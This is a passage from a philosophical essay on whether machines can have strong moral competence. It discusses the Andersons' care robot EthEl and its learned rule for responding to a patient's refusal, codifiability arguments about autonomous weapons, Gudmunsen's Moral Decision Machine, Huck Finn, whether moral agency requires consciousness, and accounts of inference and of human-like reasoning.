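The two scales make it less plausible that a machine must become more intelligent at each step up in Moor's scheme. MedEthEx ranks above the autopilot in that scheme, although it takes no action and does much simpler calculations. Moor's scheme also puts MedEthEx and EthEl in the same category, even though a person can ignore MedEthEx's advice and EthEl acts by itself. That difference matters for safety, but the moral part of the work is the same in both.

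Wallach and Allen credit both the autopilot and MedEthEx with functional morality, which overrates the autopilot. No existing machine is clearly a full ethical agent, and Moor thinks developers should aim to build explicit ethical agents.

### How the care robot scores a refusal

The learning program extracted EthEl's rule from cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health-care worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a score on each of the three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction.

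Suppose trying again to persuade the patient always gets the opposite scores to accepting her refusal. Accepting scores 0, −1 or −2 on harm, depending on how much harm the refusal would cause, and 0, −1 or −2 on doing good, depending on how much benefit she would lose. On autonomy, it scores +2 if her refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, perhaps because she doesn't understand her condition or has an irrational fear of the treatment. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, the same number as the Andersons had.

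To compare the actions, the program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again. If the refusal would lead to some harm and no loss of benefit, and isn't fully autonomous, the result is

(+1, 0, −1) − (−1, 0, +1) = (+2, 0, −2)

Four cases of this type, with answers from ethicists, are enough to suggest a general rule:

| Refusal | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right action |
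|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some harm, not fully autonomous | +2 | 0 | −2 | Try again |
| Some harm and severe loss of benefit, fully autonomous | +2 | +4 | −4 | Accept |
| Severe loss of benefit only, not fully autonomous | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |
| Mild loss of benefit only, not fully autonomous | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |

The learning program starts by assuming that every action is better than every other. This fits all the right answers, but it also fits all the wrong ones, which the program gets by swapping the two actions in each case. It then adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers every right answer and no wrong one. In the table, a severe loss of benefit justifies trying again and a mild loss doesn't, so the threshold for benefit must lie between 2 and 4. Some harm is enough even when no benefit is at stake, so the threshold for harm lies between 0 and 2. But neither harm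 nor a severe loss of benefit is enough when the refusal is fully autonomous. A rule that fits is:

The rule is to try again if the autonomy difference is at least −2, and either the harm difference is at least 1 or the benefit difference is at least 3.

With this scoring, the rule has the worker try again in seven of the 18 cases. The Andersons' program learned from four cases and reached essentially the same rule, which is to challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it involves any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The rule also gave the right answer in the other 14 cases. The Andersons took the right answers from a book by two bioethicists, Buchanan and Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists would agree. As far as they knew, nobody had stated the rule before.

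EthEl calls the overseer instead of trying again. The overseer does not enter a figure for how autonomous the resident's refusal is, and the Andersons left that condition out when they stated the robot's principle in 2010. The robot therefore decides when to call based on harm and benefit.

Suppose the resident refuses her pill at 8 a.m., the scores change at a steady rate, and missing the pill would do considerable harm (2) within four hours. After t hours, the harm score is t/2 for calling and −t/2 for not calling, a difference of t. The difference reaches the threshold of 1 after one hour, so the robot calls at 9 a.m. If missing the pill would do only some harm (1), the difference grows half as fast and the robot calls at 10 a.m. If missing it would do no harm but would lose a considerable benefit over 12 hours, the difference in benefit grows by a third of a point per hour and reaches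 3 at 5 p.m., when the robot calls. If the benefit is small, the difference never exceeds 2 and the robot never calls.

The robot makes sensible decisions with a little arithmetic, getting help quickly for a heart drug and leaving the resident alone about a vitamin.

### Where the scores run out

If the pill that made the resident dizzy offers only a small benefit, her remark doesn't change the overseer's figures, so the robot never calls anyone. A nurse would report the dizziness straight away, because the pill may be harming the resident.

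The Andersons expected their scheme to need revision. If two morally different cases get the same scores, a designer can add levels to the scale or new duties to the list. Neither change would help here. The duty to avoid harm is already on the list and the scale can represent the harm the pill might do, but the robot has no way to turn the words "it made me dizzy" into a score.

The Andersons concentrate on the ethical decision itself and leave gathering information to AI research in general. In both their systems, a person supplies the information. MedEthEx could cope with the dizzy resident because a nurse using it would hear the remark, realise that taking the pill might be harmful, and answer the program's questions accordingly. The same rule would then give a sensible answer, but only because the nurse understood what the resident said.

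Other methods of deciding have the same difficulty. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) compares several of them using the fable of the ant, which works all summer, and the grasshopper, which plays and has to beg for food in winter. The designer draws a diagram of the possible situations, with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. An agent that judges actions by their consequences searches the diagram much as a chess program searches for moves. A designer can make an agent follow rules by deleting the arrows for forbidden actions.

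But if the grasshopper has a gun, which the diagram leaves out, the ant that judges by consequences refuses to share its food and gets shot, because it could not foresee that outcome. The rule-following ant gets shot too, although its action still counts as right by its rules. Bench-Capon says that people can adapt when they see the gun, and that building this ability into software is far harder. He adds that a truly ethical agent must be able to consider breaking a rule, which an agent cannot do if its designer has deleted the arrows.

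Bench-Capon proposes an agent that ranks values and needs. For example, it would not put its own higher needs, such as self-fulfilment, above someone else's need for food. He argues that such an agent could take exceptional circumstances into account without a new diagram. It may be able to weigh them, but it would first have to notice the circumstances and see which needs they affect.

A simpler robot that called the doctor after every refusal would get the dizzy resident's case right without understanding what she said. It would also get the case of the stopped prescription right, since the doctor could confirm the daughter's report. This robot has little moral competence, yet it handles two situations that nobody described to it. However, it would also report every skipped vitamin, which overrides the resident's choices for no good reason and wastes the doctor's time. And it would be no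 use when nobody could answer, as with the patient in severe pain whose robot had lost its connection. Premise 2 is therefore too strong as it stands, because a machine needs range of its own only if it has to handle unforeseen situations well without passing them to a person.

### A ladybird on the carpet

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that even fairly simple machines can make moral decisions. She starts from a standard view, which goes back to David Hume, that a reason for acting combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has it. A moral reason has the same structure, with a moral attitude in place of the ordinary desire.

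Whether machines have beliefs and desires is controversial. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, would attribute them to any system whose behaviour people can predict best by doing so, whatever is going on inside it. Misselhorn thinks this makes moral agency too easy for machines to attain. She requires internal states that work in the machine as beliefs and desires do in a person. These can be quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which need not involve consciousness. She counts a machine that decides on the basis of such states as a functional moral agent, but doesn't hold it morally responsible for what it does. She also notes that such machines have so far reasoned morally only in particular domains.

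Misselhorn's simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that comes across a ladybird. It could suck up the ladybird, steer round it or chase it away. Ordinary models can't make this choice, but researchers have tried to equip a prototype with an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account. If it works, the prototype has something like a belief that there is a ladybird ahead and something like a desire not to kill it, which together make it steer away. Misselhorn thinks it is reasonable to call this a moral decision, because it is based on the consideration that killing animals without a reason is wrong.

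Misselhorn answers the objection that the designers made the decision by arguing that they can't foresee everything their systems will do. Her example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go with moves its programmers could not have anticipated. This reply is good for Go but weaker for the ladybird, because an engineer who programs a vacuum cleaner to steer round ladybirds has anticipated that decision. It is better to say that the engineer set the policy and the machine applies it, much as a junior nurse applies a hospital's policy when she decides whom to wake for medication.

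On this reading, the prototype does make moral decisions, and it needs little more than a way to recognise ladybirds and a rule about what to do when it detects one. But it can handle very few situations. It might steer just as carefully round a dead or plastic ladybird, and it would have no way to decide what to do if the householder said the insects were ruining her plants.

### What the range condition adds

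Misselhorn's vacuum cleaner and the Andersons' robot both count against the view that every moral decision takes a lot of intelligence. They fit the more careful claim that only strong moral competence needs high intelligence. Strong moral competence combines a range condition and a grounds condition, and the failures with the dizzy resident and the armed grasshopper involve only the range condition. A robot that could turn anything a resident might say into the right scores would need a great deal of intelligence, even if it cared nothing for moral reasons and produced the scores only because its training had rewarded accurate ones. The range condition is therefore enough to require high intelligence. Whether the grounds condition requires more depends on what deciding for moral reasons involves.

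Most of the intelligence needed to handle a wide range of situations is also not specifically moral. To understand what "it made me dizzy" implies, the robot has to know about pills, falls and why people mention things, as a good pharmacist's assistant would. Once the robot understands the remark, it can use the Andersons' rule to make much of the moral judgment with a few subtractions, at least in cases where ethicists agree.

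## Deciding for moral reasons

A care robot might report a resident's dizziness only because its training had rewarded such reports. If it did equally well in every other situation, it would meet the range condition, but it would still fail the grounds condition if moral reasons played no part in its decisions. According to premise 3, strong moral competence requires reasoning about moral reasons, not just following built-in rules.

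### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. But he does this only because honesty is good for business. Kant says the shopkeeper acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. A rival who charged the same prices because it would be wrong to cheat a child would be acting from duty.

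On an ordinary day, customers couldn't tell the two shops apart. But suppose a tourist comes in who doesn't know the local coins and will never return. Kant's shopkeeper would lose nothing by overcharging him, but the rival's reason not to overcharge would still apply.

This helps explain what premise 2 left open, which is why a machine needs to meet the grounds condition if all anyone wants is good behaviour. A machine that does the right thing for a reason other than the moral one is only as reliable as the connection between the two reasons. Designers can check that connection in situations they have thought of, but premise 1 concerns the situations they haven't. A care robot that had learned to minimise complaints would usually look after people well, but it would have no reason to bring water to a resident who was too confused to complain.

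But the selfish shopkeeper might stay honest all his life in a small town where everybody talks, and people who act for moral reasons still make mistakes. So the point about reliability shows at most that the grounds condition is a practical necessity. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* makes the stronger claim that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own moral judgments.

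### Can anyone write moral judgment down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines can't make moral judgments at all. Their subject was autonomous weapons, and they gave two arguments. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the first in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable.
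2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser call moral judgment codifiable if universal rules could capture the true moral theory and someone with no moral education could apply those rules competently in any situation. They think that their argument, if it works, holds for every future AI system and in every possible world, so they are claiming a conceptual necessity.

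They spend most of their effort arguing that moral judgment can't be codified. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will seem wrong in some cases, and Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, who thinks that moral judgment always depends on the details of the case. For example, the fact that a joke would make someone laugh is usually a reason to tell it, but it is a reason against telling it to a patient with fresh stitches. Even philosophers who believe in general principles often think it takes judgment to see when a principle applies.

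Danaher finds this plausible but says he wouldn't bet his life on it. There is also a limit to how uncodifiable morality can be. On a well-defended view that Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, relies on, moral facts supervene on ordinary facts, which means that two situations can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If x and y are complete descriptions of the ordinary facts in two situations, and R(x) is the set of right actions in x, then

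x = y ⇒ R(x) = R(y)

R is therefore a function, and a table could in principle list its values for any finite number of situations. McDowell and Dancy can accept this. They deny only that a usable set of rules would give the same answers, and nobody could learn or use a table with a line for every situation.

The other premise is that machines can make moral judgments only if moral judgment can be codified. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser rely here on Hubert Dreyfus's argument that the step-by-step instructions computers follow can never reproduce the tacit knowledge people use in making decisions. But those instructions don't have to be moral rules. A programmer can give a neural network thousands of cases that people have already judged, along with a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match theirs, without anyone writing a rule for judging. Danaher raises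 this objection, and adds that engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain without knowing what principles it follows. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that people also struggle to write down how to play Go at an expert level, yet machines have learned to play that well.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could reply that the trained network is a code, since it consists of a finite list of numbers and a procedure for combining them. That is true, but it changes the meaning of "codifiable". If the word means that some mechanical procedure gives the right answers, then machines do need moral judgment to be codifiable, but McDowell and Dancy haven't shown that it isn't codifiable in this sense. If it means that someone could state the procedure as moral rules for people to apply, McDowell and Dancy may well be right that moral judgment isn't codifiable, but machines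 don't need it to be. The argument fails because no single meaning makes both premises plausible.

Learning from examples has a different weakness. Suppose that in nearly all the training cases, the patients who understood their condition happened to use medical terms. The network may learn to accept any refusal that contains medical terms. Like Kant's shopkeeper, it would usually be right in similar cases but for the wrong reason, and it would override a well-informed resident who refused in plain language.

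### The soldier without a conscience

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument is about exactly this. It grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine's moral decisions might be as good as a person's. In outline:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of the action.
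3. Machines cannot have these attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting machines decide to kill, however good their decisions are.

They support the first premise with just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how war may be fought. The theory requires right intention. They also imagine a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but out of hatred, and a sociopathic soldier who can't appreciate moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose.

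Danaher tests the premise by imagining a soldier with sound moral judgment who chooses a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene. Danaher compares him with an autonomous weapon that can't use moral reasons but chooses wrongly only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, the soldier makes 200 wrong choices and the weapon 50. It is hard to justify the 150 extra deaths to the victims by saying that the soldier had better reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that weapons may make fewer factual and practical mistakes, and that a large enough improvement could outweigh their objection. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that weapons that can't act for the wrong reason are preferable to ordinary soldiers, who only probably act for the right reason.

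The sociopath example is also weaker evidence than it seems. People are uneasy about him partly because they expect him to do something terrible when nobody is watching. In the example he never does, but that is hard to keep in mind when considering how one feels about him. To the extent that the unease comes from fear of what he might do, it supports only the practical point about reliability.

The third premise depends on what beliefs and desires are. Misselhorn's functional account allows machines to have states that function as beliefs and desires. Gudmunsen reaches a similar view by comparing machines with groups. People say that a company believes its rival will cut prices, and this can be true because of how the company is organised and what it does, although it has no brain. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) discusses the philosopher Deborah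 Johnson's objection that a computer's intentionality comes from its designers. This objection is convincing for the Andersons' robot when it acts on figures an overseer has typed in, but less convincing for a network that has picked up a pattern nobody intended, such as accepting refusals that contain medical terms.

### A machine that copies human decisions

Gudmunsen has a counterexample to the claim that machines can't respond to moral reasons, which he calls the Moral Decision Machine. In the distant future, its designers build a database of moral decisions from hundreds of years of human history. Each entry, or snapshot, records the facts of a situation, including people's roles and relationships, together with what the person did. The machine then works as follows:

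1. It records the facts of its own situation in the same way, using sensors, internet searches and its memory.
2. It looks for a snapshot of a relevantly identical situation.
3. It does exactly what the human in that snapshot did.
4. If the situation changes significantly, it searches again.

In a hostage crisis, for example, the machine would note the number of entrances, the time of night and the hostage-taker's history. It would find a past siege that matches and do what the negotiator did there, including explaining its actions and instructing other people. Nobody has given it any moral rules, and it has no emotions. Gudmunsen argues that it still responds to the moral reasons, because the negotiator responded to them and, by supervenience, the same reasons are present in the current crisis.

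Gudmunsen admits that the machine might be erratic. If the hostage-taker in the snapshot surrendered after patient negotiation but the present one doesn't, the machine has to find a new snapshot, which may come from a negotiator who wanted to storm the building at once. He thinks such swings would be tolerable because most negotiators respond to roughly the same reasons. He also considers the objection that the judgment isn't the machine's own. He replies that a person's actions are still her own when she uses a calculator to respond to a reason, and that the database belongs to the machine as much as a brain belongs to a person.

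The weak point is the phrase "relevantly identical". Suppose the database records a nurse accepting a resident's refusal of a vitamin, and the machine now faces a resident who refuses the same vitamin and mentions feeling dizzy. The situations match only if the dizziness doesn't matter, which a morally competent nurse would have to judge. Gudmunsen's designers would adjust how close a match has to be until most people agreed that the matching accounted for every morally relevant difference. Much of the moral judgment would then go into the matching. The example may still show that a machine can respond to moral reasons, but not that it can do so merely by looking up past cases.

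Gudmunsen himself denies that the machine is a moral agent, because it depends on moral deference, which means treating someone else's view as sufficient evidence of what is right. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to have doubts about eating it. She asks a reliable friend, who says it is wrong, and she accepts this without further thought. Many philosophers feel something has gone wrong here, though they would see no problem if Eleanor had taken her friend's word about a train time.

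They disagree about what has gone wrong. Hills says that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of how moral reasons support moral conclusions, so she might not realise that eating chicken is wrong too. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think the problem is that her new belief doesn't express her own character or values. Others see only the practical difficulty of knowing whose moral judgment to trust. Gudmunsen thinks only the second explanation counts against his machine. It responds to moral reasons, but it does so through other people's values, so it isn't autonomous and therefore isn't responsible for what it does.

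He also says that the machine has moral understanding because it responds adequately to moral reasons. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that it might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it acts on. A pupil who copies from the best mathematician in the class will get the right answers, and if the questions had been different, his answers would have been too. In that sense his answers respond to the mathematics, but he understands none of it and is stuck when his neighbour is away. The Moral Decision Machine is stuck in the same way when no snapshot fits. So an agent can respond to moral reasons without understanding them, provided someone else has already dealt with a similar case.

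Gudmunsen suspects that many artificial systems defer in this way, including those that learn from human feedback and perhaps large language models. But children also get their first moral beliefs from other people, which even philosophers who distrust moral deference usually accept. Someone who learns from other people's judgments can still understand morality if they can judge cases their teachers never discussed and sometimes show that their teachers were wrong.

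### What Huckleberry Finn responds to

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as the adults around him do, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men looking for runaways ask about the man on the raft, Huck can't go through with it and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he feels sure he has done wrong.

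The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit for this. As they travelled together, Jim told him about his hopes and fears, and Huck came to see him as a person like himself. Huck never puts this into words or changes his opinion about slavery, but it is why he can't hand Jim over. Handing Jim over would be wrong because he is a person, so Huck acts for the right reason while believing that he is doing the wrong thing.

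Arpaly's reading shows that "because it is right" can mean two things. It can mean that the action's rightness motivates the agent, who must then believe that the action is right. Kant had something like this in mind, since he also denied moral worth to people who help others merely out of sympathy. Or it can mean that the agent is moved by whatever makes the action right, such as the fact that Jim is a person or that a customer is a child who can't count her change. Huck's action fits only the second sense. The grounds condition also requires only the second sense, because it refers to the moral reasons that bear on a decision and not to beliefs about rightness.

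Huck's explicit reasoning implies that he should turn Jim in, because he has a principle against helping to steal and believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property. An explicit ethical agent with the same principle and belief would turn him in. Being able to represent moral principles and apply them correctly is therefore not enough to meet the grounds condition, and if Arpaly is right, it isn't necessary either.

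One might object that Huck is only being loyal to a friend. If so, he would have handed over a runaway he disliked, and the fact that Jim is a person would not explain Huck's choice. The novel doesn't settle this, but it suggests that Huck's insight is unreliable. Near the end, Jim is locked in a hut, and Tom Sawyer turns a simple rescue into a long game with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck has doubts but goes along. Someone who could have said why Jim mattered might have found it easier to refuse.

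Premise 3 therefore needs a weaker reading. If it means that every morally competent decision involves deliberating about principles, Huck is a counterexample, and so are the many quick moral judgments psychologists have studied. If reasoning means drawing a conclusion from information because the information supports it, Huck may well be reasoning when he protects Jim, and the premise could still be true. Explicit reasoning is still useful for keeping decisions consistent, explaining them to others and noticing mistakes. These are good practical grounds for wanting it in a care robot, but a machine without it might still be able to respond to moral reasons.

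A neural network could be in Huck's position if it had no stored principles but reliably reacted to the facts that matter, such as a resident's pain or her understanding of her illness. Formosa and Ryan would count a network trained on ethical data as a potential explicit ethical agent if it could adapt to new situations. Whether the network responds to pain or to something that usually accompanies pain is partly an empirical question. Researchers can investigate it by changing one fact at a time, as they have begun to do with language models.

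### Does a moral agent have to feel?

A machine perhaps can't feel sorry for someone, as Huck does for Jim. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that people need to make moral decisions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz developed this worry in 2021 using the idea of a moral zombie, a creature that behaves as people do but has no experiences. She argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt any. To an algorithm, values would be items on a list with numbers attached. She concludes that something that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

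Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that the standard conditions for being a morally accountable agent all presuppose consciousness, but Behdadi and Munthe list him among those who think consciousness may be necessary for moral responsibility but not for moral agency. Either reading leaves room for moral machines, because Himma thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human being.

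Floridi and Sanders had already defended the opposite view, which they called "mind-less morality", in 2004. They argue that the conditions for moral agency depend on how abstractly one describes the familiar human examples. Described in detail, those examples include thoughts and feelings. At a higher level of abstraction, three features remain:

- interactivity, which means that the agent and its surroundings affect each other;
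- independence, which means that the agent can change its own state without an immediate outside cause;
- adaptability, which means that it can change how it does this in the light of what happens.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent with these features as a moral agent if its actions can do moral good or evil. By that standard, a thermostat that learned a family's habits could be a moral agent, since it could leave a baby in a freezing room. Such a broad category may be useful, for example in deciding which systems to monitor or switch off. But the thermostat responds only to the temperature and the schedule, not to the fact that the baby is cold and suffering. Their conditions are therefore too weak to show that a machine without feelings could meet the grounds condition.

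They also argue that moral agency must consist of observable features, because people cannot observe one another's experiences and so judge who is a moral agent by what they can observe. But the features people use to recognise something need not be what makes it that thing. Shoppers judge a banknote by how it looks and feels, even though whether it is genuine depends on who printed it. Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans, because people have better grounds for thinking that other humans are conscious. This version has the same problem, but it does show that a rule allowing only conscious machines to make moral decisions would be hard to apply. *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026) also discusses how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious.

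A more direct reply to Véliz is to ask whether each ability that moral agency requires depends on consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, does this for four abilities: acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. She concludes that none of them requires consciousness, and that a non-conscious system could act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler imagines systems that identify what matters morally in a situation and act from morality, as the rival of Kant's shopkeeper does, but without feeling anything.

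Véliz and Semler disagree mainly about understanding. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, but they could still learn that pain is bad for those who feel it and make sacrifices to spare them. This suggests that someone can treat pain as a moral reason without knowing what it feels like. Véliz could answer that these people have felt fear and grief and can imagine pain by analogy, whereas an algorithm has no feelings to draw on. Human cases can't settle whether moral understanding requires feeling, because every human who makes moral decisions has felt something.

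Valuing something can mean that it matters to the agent, so that the agent feels its loss, or that the agent gives it weight in decisions because of what it is. The first probably requires consciousness, but nobody has shown that the second requires feeling, and the grounds condition requires only the second. Feelings may be how people evolved to give weight to other people's suffering. A machine without feelings would need some other way to do so, but finding one is a design problem.

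Responsibility might still require feeling. Behdadi and Munthe describe the argument that there is no point in blaming something that can't feel shame or remorse. King and Carruthers (2022) accept in *Responsibility and Consciousness* that lack of awareness often excuses people, but argue that consciousness is not necessary for moral responsibility. Blame has purposes besides making people feel bad. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, they need to interpret blame and respond to it properly. If a robot changed its behaviour after fair criticism, people would have a reason to criticise it even if it felt no remorse.

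Behdadi and Munthe think that the two sides of the debate over machine moral agency use terms such as "autonomy" and "moral agency" in different senses, so it is often unclear whether they are answering the same question. On what Behdadi and Munthe call the standard view, a moral agent must have consciousness, rationality, and free will or autonomy. Functionalists such as Floridi and Sanders require only certain behaviour and reactions, which defenders of the standard view regard as signs of those inner capacities. A person could accept the standard view in theory and still treat any machine that showed all the signs as if it were a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe therefore propose setting the theoretical dispute aside and asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding someone responsible.

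A care home could use this approach to decide whether its robot may give a painkiller when the connection to the supervisor is down. The managers would ask how often the robot gets such cases right, whether it can explain its decisions and who will answer for its mistakes. They wouldn't have to settle whether the robot has experiences. They would still have reason to find out whether it responds to the patient's pain or only to something that usually accompanies pain, because that affects how well its past record predicts its behavior in new cases.

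## What makes reasoning human-like

A care robot could respond to a patient's pain without any of the thoughts a nurse would have. According to premise 4, its reasoning must still resemble human reasoning. Scheutz's phrase "mechanisms analogous to humans" does not specify how close the resemblance has to be, or in what respect. The premise also assumes that people reach good moral decisions by reasoning, which some psychologists doubt.

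### What counts as reasoning

Reasoning is something a thinker does, whereas an argument, in logic, is a set of statements consisting of premises and a conclusion. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, the philosopher Paul Boghossian (2019) describes reasoning as a psychological transition, for example from one belief to another. But many such transitions aren't reasoning. A woman might notice that her new pills are blue, think of the sea, and then remember that her sister lives on the coast. Each thought causes the next but doesn't support it.

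Boghossian proposes that the missing requirement is the Taking Condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and must draw it because of that. A resident who thinks "these pills made me dizzy yesterday, so they will probably make me dizzy today" meets the condition if she sees the first thought as a reason for the second.

A story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 makes trouble for this. Achilles shows a tortoise two premises and a conclusion:

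- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C, but asks why it should accept Z on the strength of what are now three premises. Achilles then needs a statement D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and after that he needs another, so he never gets to Z.

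If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do, this belief looks very much like Carroll's C. It is one more premise, so the thinker would then have to take the larger set of premises to support the conclusion, and so on. At some point the thinker has to move from premises to conclusion by following a rule without first consulting a statement of it.

The condition also seems too demanding for ordinary thinkers. Boghossian himself discusses an adult who learns that it has rained and concludes that the streets are wet, too quickly to have a separate thought about whether the premise supports the conclusion, and a child playing hide and seek who draws a conclusion from seeing his friend's bicycle.

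Weaker accounts are easier for a machine to satisfy. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, hold that the core of inference is a transition between sentence-like mental representations, guided by a rule built into the system's architecture. They think such a transition is enough for implicitly taking the premises to support the conclusion, but that doing so explicitly requires more. The Andersons' care robot certainly has a built-in rule, but it is doubtful that its three numerical scores are sentence-like representations. Wright (2012) points out that a thinker can also infer from a supposition, or even from something she thinks is false, to see what would follow. So a robot that works out what would happen if the resident skipped her pill could be inferring, even if it does not believe she will skip it.

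*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) drops the Taking Condition and proposes a different test. It is absurd to say "it's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", although both halves could be true. The paper argues that inference can be absurd in a similar way, and that a good account has to explain why. An example might be "the pills made her dizzy, so they'll make her dizzy again, but the first is no reason to believe the second".

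The weaker accounts may count too many systems as reasoners. The philosopher Jerry Fodor described a machine that only changes the shapes of symbols. Its designer has arranged for it to turn one symbol into another exactly when the statement the first expresses logically implies the statement the second expresses. Smithies objects that, intuitively, someone could build this machine without building a rational thinker. That intuition is hard to assess without knowing what the machine lacks. It might lack experience, which is a question about consciousness, or it might be unable to tell when a conclusion has lost its support, which would show in its behaviour.

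The second possibility gives a usable standard. A system counts as drawing a conclusion because the information supports it if, across a wide range of cases, the system would not have drawn the conclusion without that support and would give it up if the support were lost. Suppose the resident remembers that she skipped breakfast on the day she felt dizzy. A robot reasoning about the pills would then become less sure that they caused the dizziness. This standard does not require the robot to reason as a human would.

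### Four kinds of likeness

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for a system that processes information. The computational level describes what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level describes how it represents the information and the steps it takes. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

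A schoolgirl adding 27 and 15 writes one number under the other, adds 7 and 5, writes down 2, carries the 1 and gets 42. A carpenter lays a 15-centimetre strip of wood end to end with a 27-centimetre strip and measures the total. The two methods are the same at the computational level, since both give the sum of any two numbers, within the limits of the paper and the tape measure. They differ at the algorithmic level, because the carpenter's method has no digits and no carrying. The mechanical calculator that Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s is closer to the schoolgirl's method, though it uses metal parts instead of nerve cells. It has a wheel for each digit, and it carries by moving the next wheel on by one when a wheel passes nine.

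The schoolgirl and the carpenter get similar results, and the schoolgirl and the calculator also follow similar steps. The calculator's mechanism differs from hers, but another person who adds in columns would be like her in mechanism too. Marr's three levels don't cover likeness of experience. The schoolgirl may hear the words "carry the one" in her head, but someone could describe what she does at all three levels without saying what it is like for her.

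Premise 4 therefore has at least four versions. To have strong moral competence, a machine must:

- reach the decisions that people who reason well would reach (results);
- get there by the steps that people go through (steps);
- have physical parts that work as a human brain does (mechanism);
- undergo what people undergo when they reason about moral questions (experience).

The results version is plausible if it allows for human error and disagreement. Nearly all examples of good moral decisions come from people, so a machine would be hard to call competent if every thoughtful person thought its decisions were wrong. But this version requires only good moral performance over a wide range of situations, which a robot could achieve by deciding very differently from a person.

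The mechanism version is the least plausible, because nobody has explained why moral reasons should need nerve cells. Defining a capacity to include its physical implementation in people also makes experiments pointless, as Millière and Rathkopf (2024) note in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, because a silicon computer then lacks the capacity by definition. The experience version holds only if an agent has to feel in order to give weight to other people's suffering, which nobody has shown.

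That leaves the steps version, which is probably what Scheutz has in mind. Its plausibility depends on how finely one describes the steps. In a coarse description, a nurse notices the facts that matter, weighs what they count for and against, decides, and reconsiders if something new comes up. A machine that did nothing of this kind could hardly meet the grounds condition. But these steps aren't specifically human, since any agent that decided for moral reasons would need something like them. In a finer description, the nurse remembers a patient who fell last winter, pictures the resident on the bathroom floor and feels uneasy. To defend premise 4 at that level, one would have to show that no other series of steps works as well. One would also have to know which steps people take, and relying on their own accounts is risky.

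### Judgments without reasons

In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy, told 30 people a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once, as an experiment. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. An interviewer asked whether what they did was all right, then argued against every reason people gave for condemning it. If they mentioned inbreeding, for example, he reminded them of the contraception. At the start, 20% said it was all right, and by the end 32% did. The rest still condemned it, and many eventually said that they couldn't explain why but just knew it was wrong, a state Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

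Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used the result to argue against the view that moral reasoning causes moral judgment. He thinks a moral judgment usually starts as an intuition that appears suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to justify the judgment to others. If he is right, premise 4 has the odd consequence that a robot deliberating its way to each moral decision would be less like a human than one that reacted at once and made up its reasons later.

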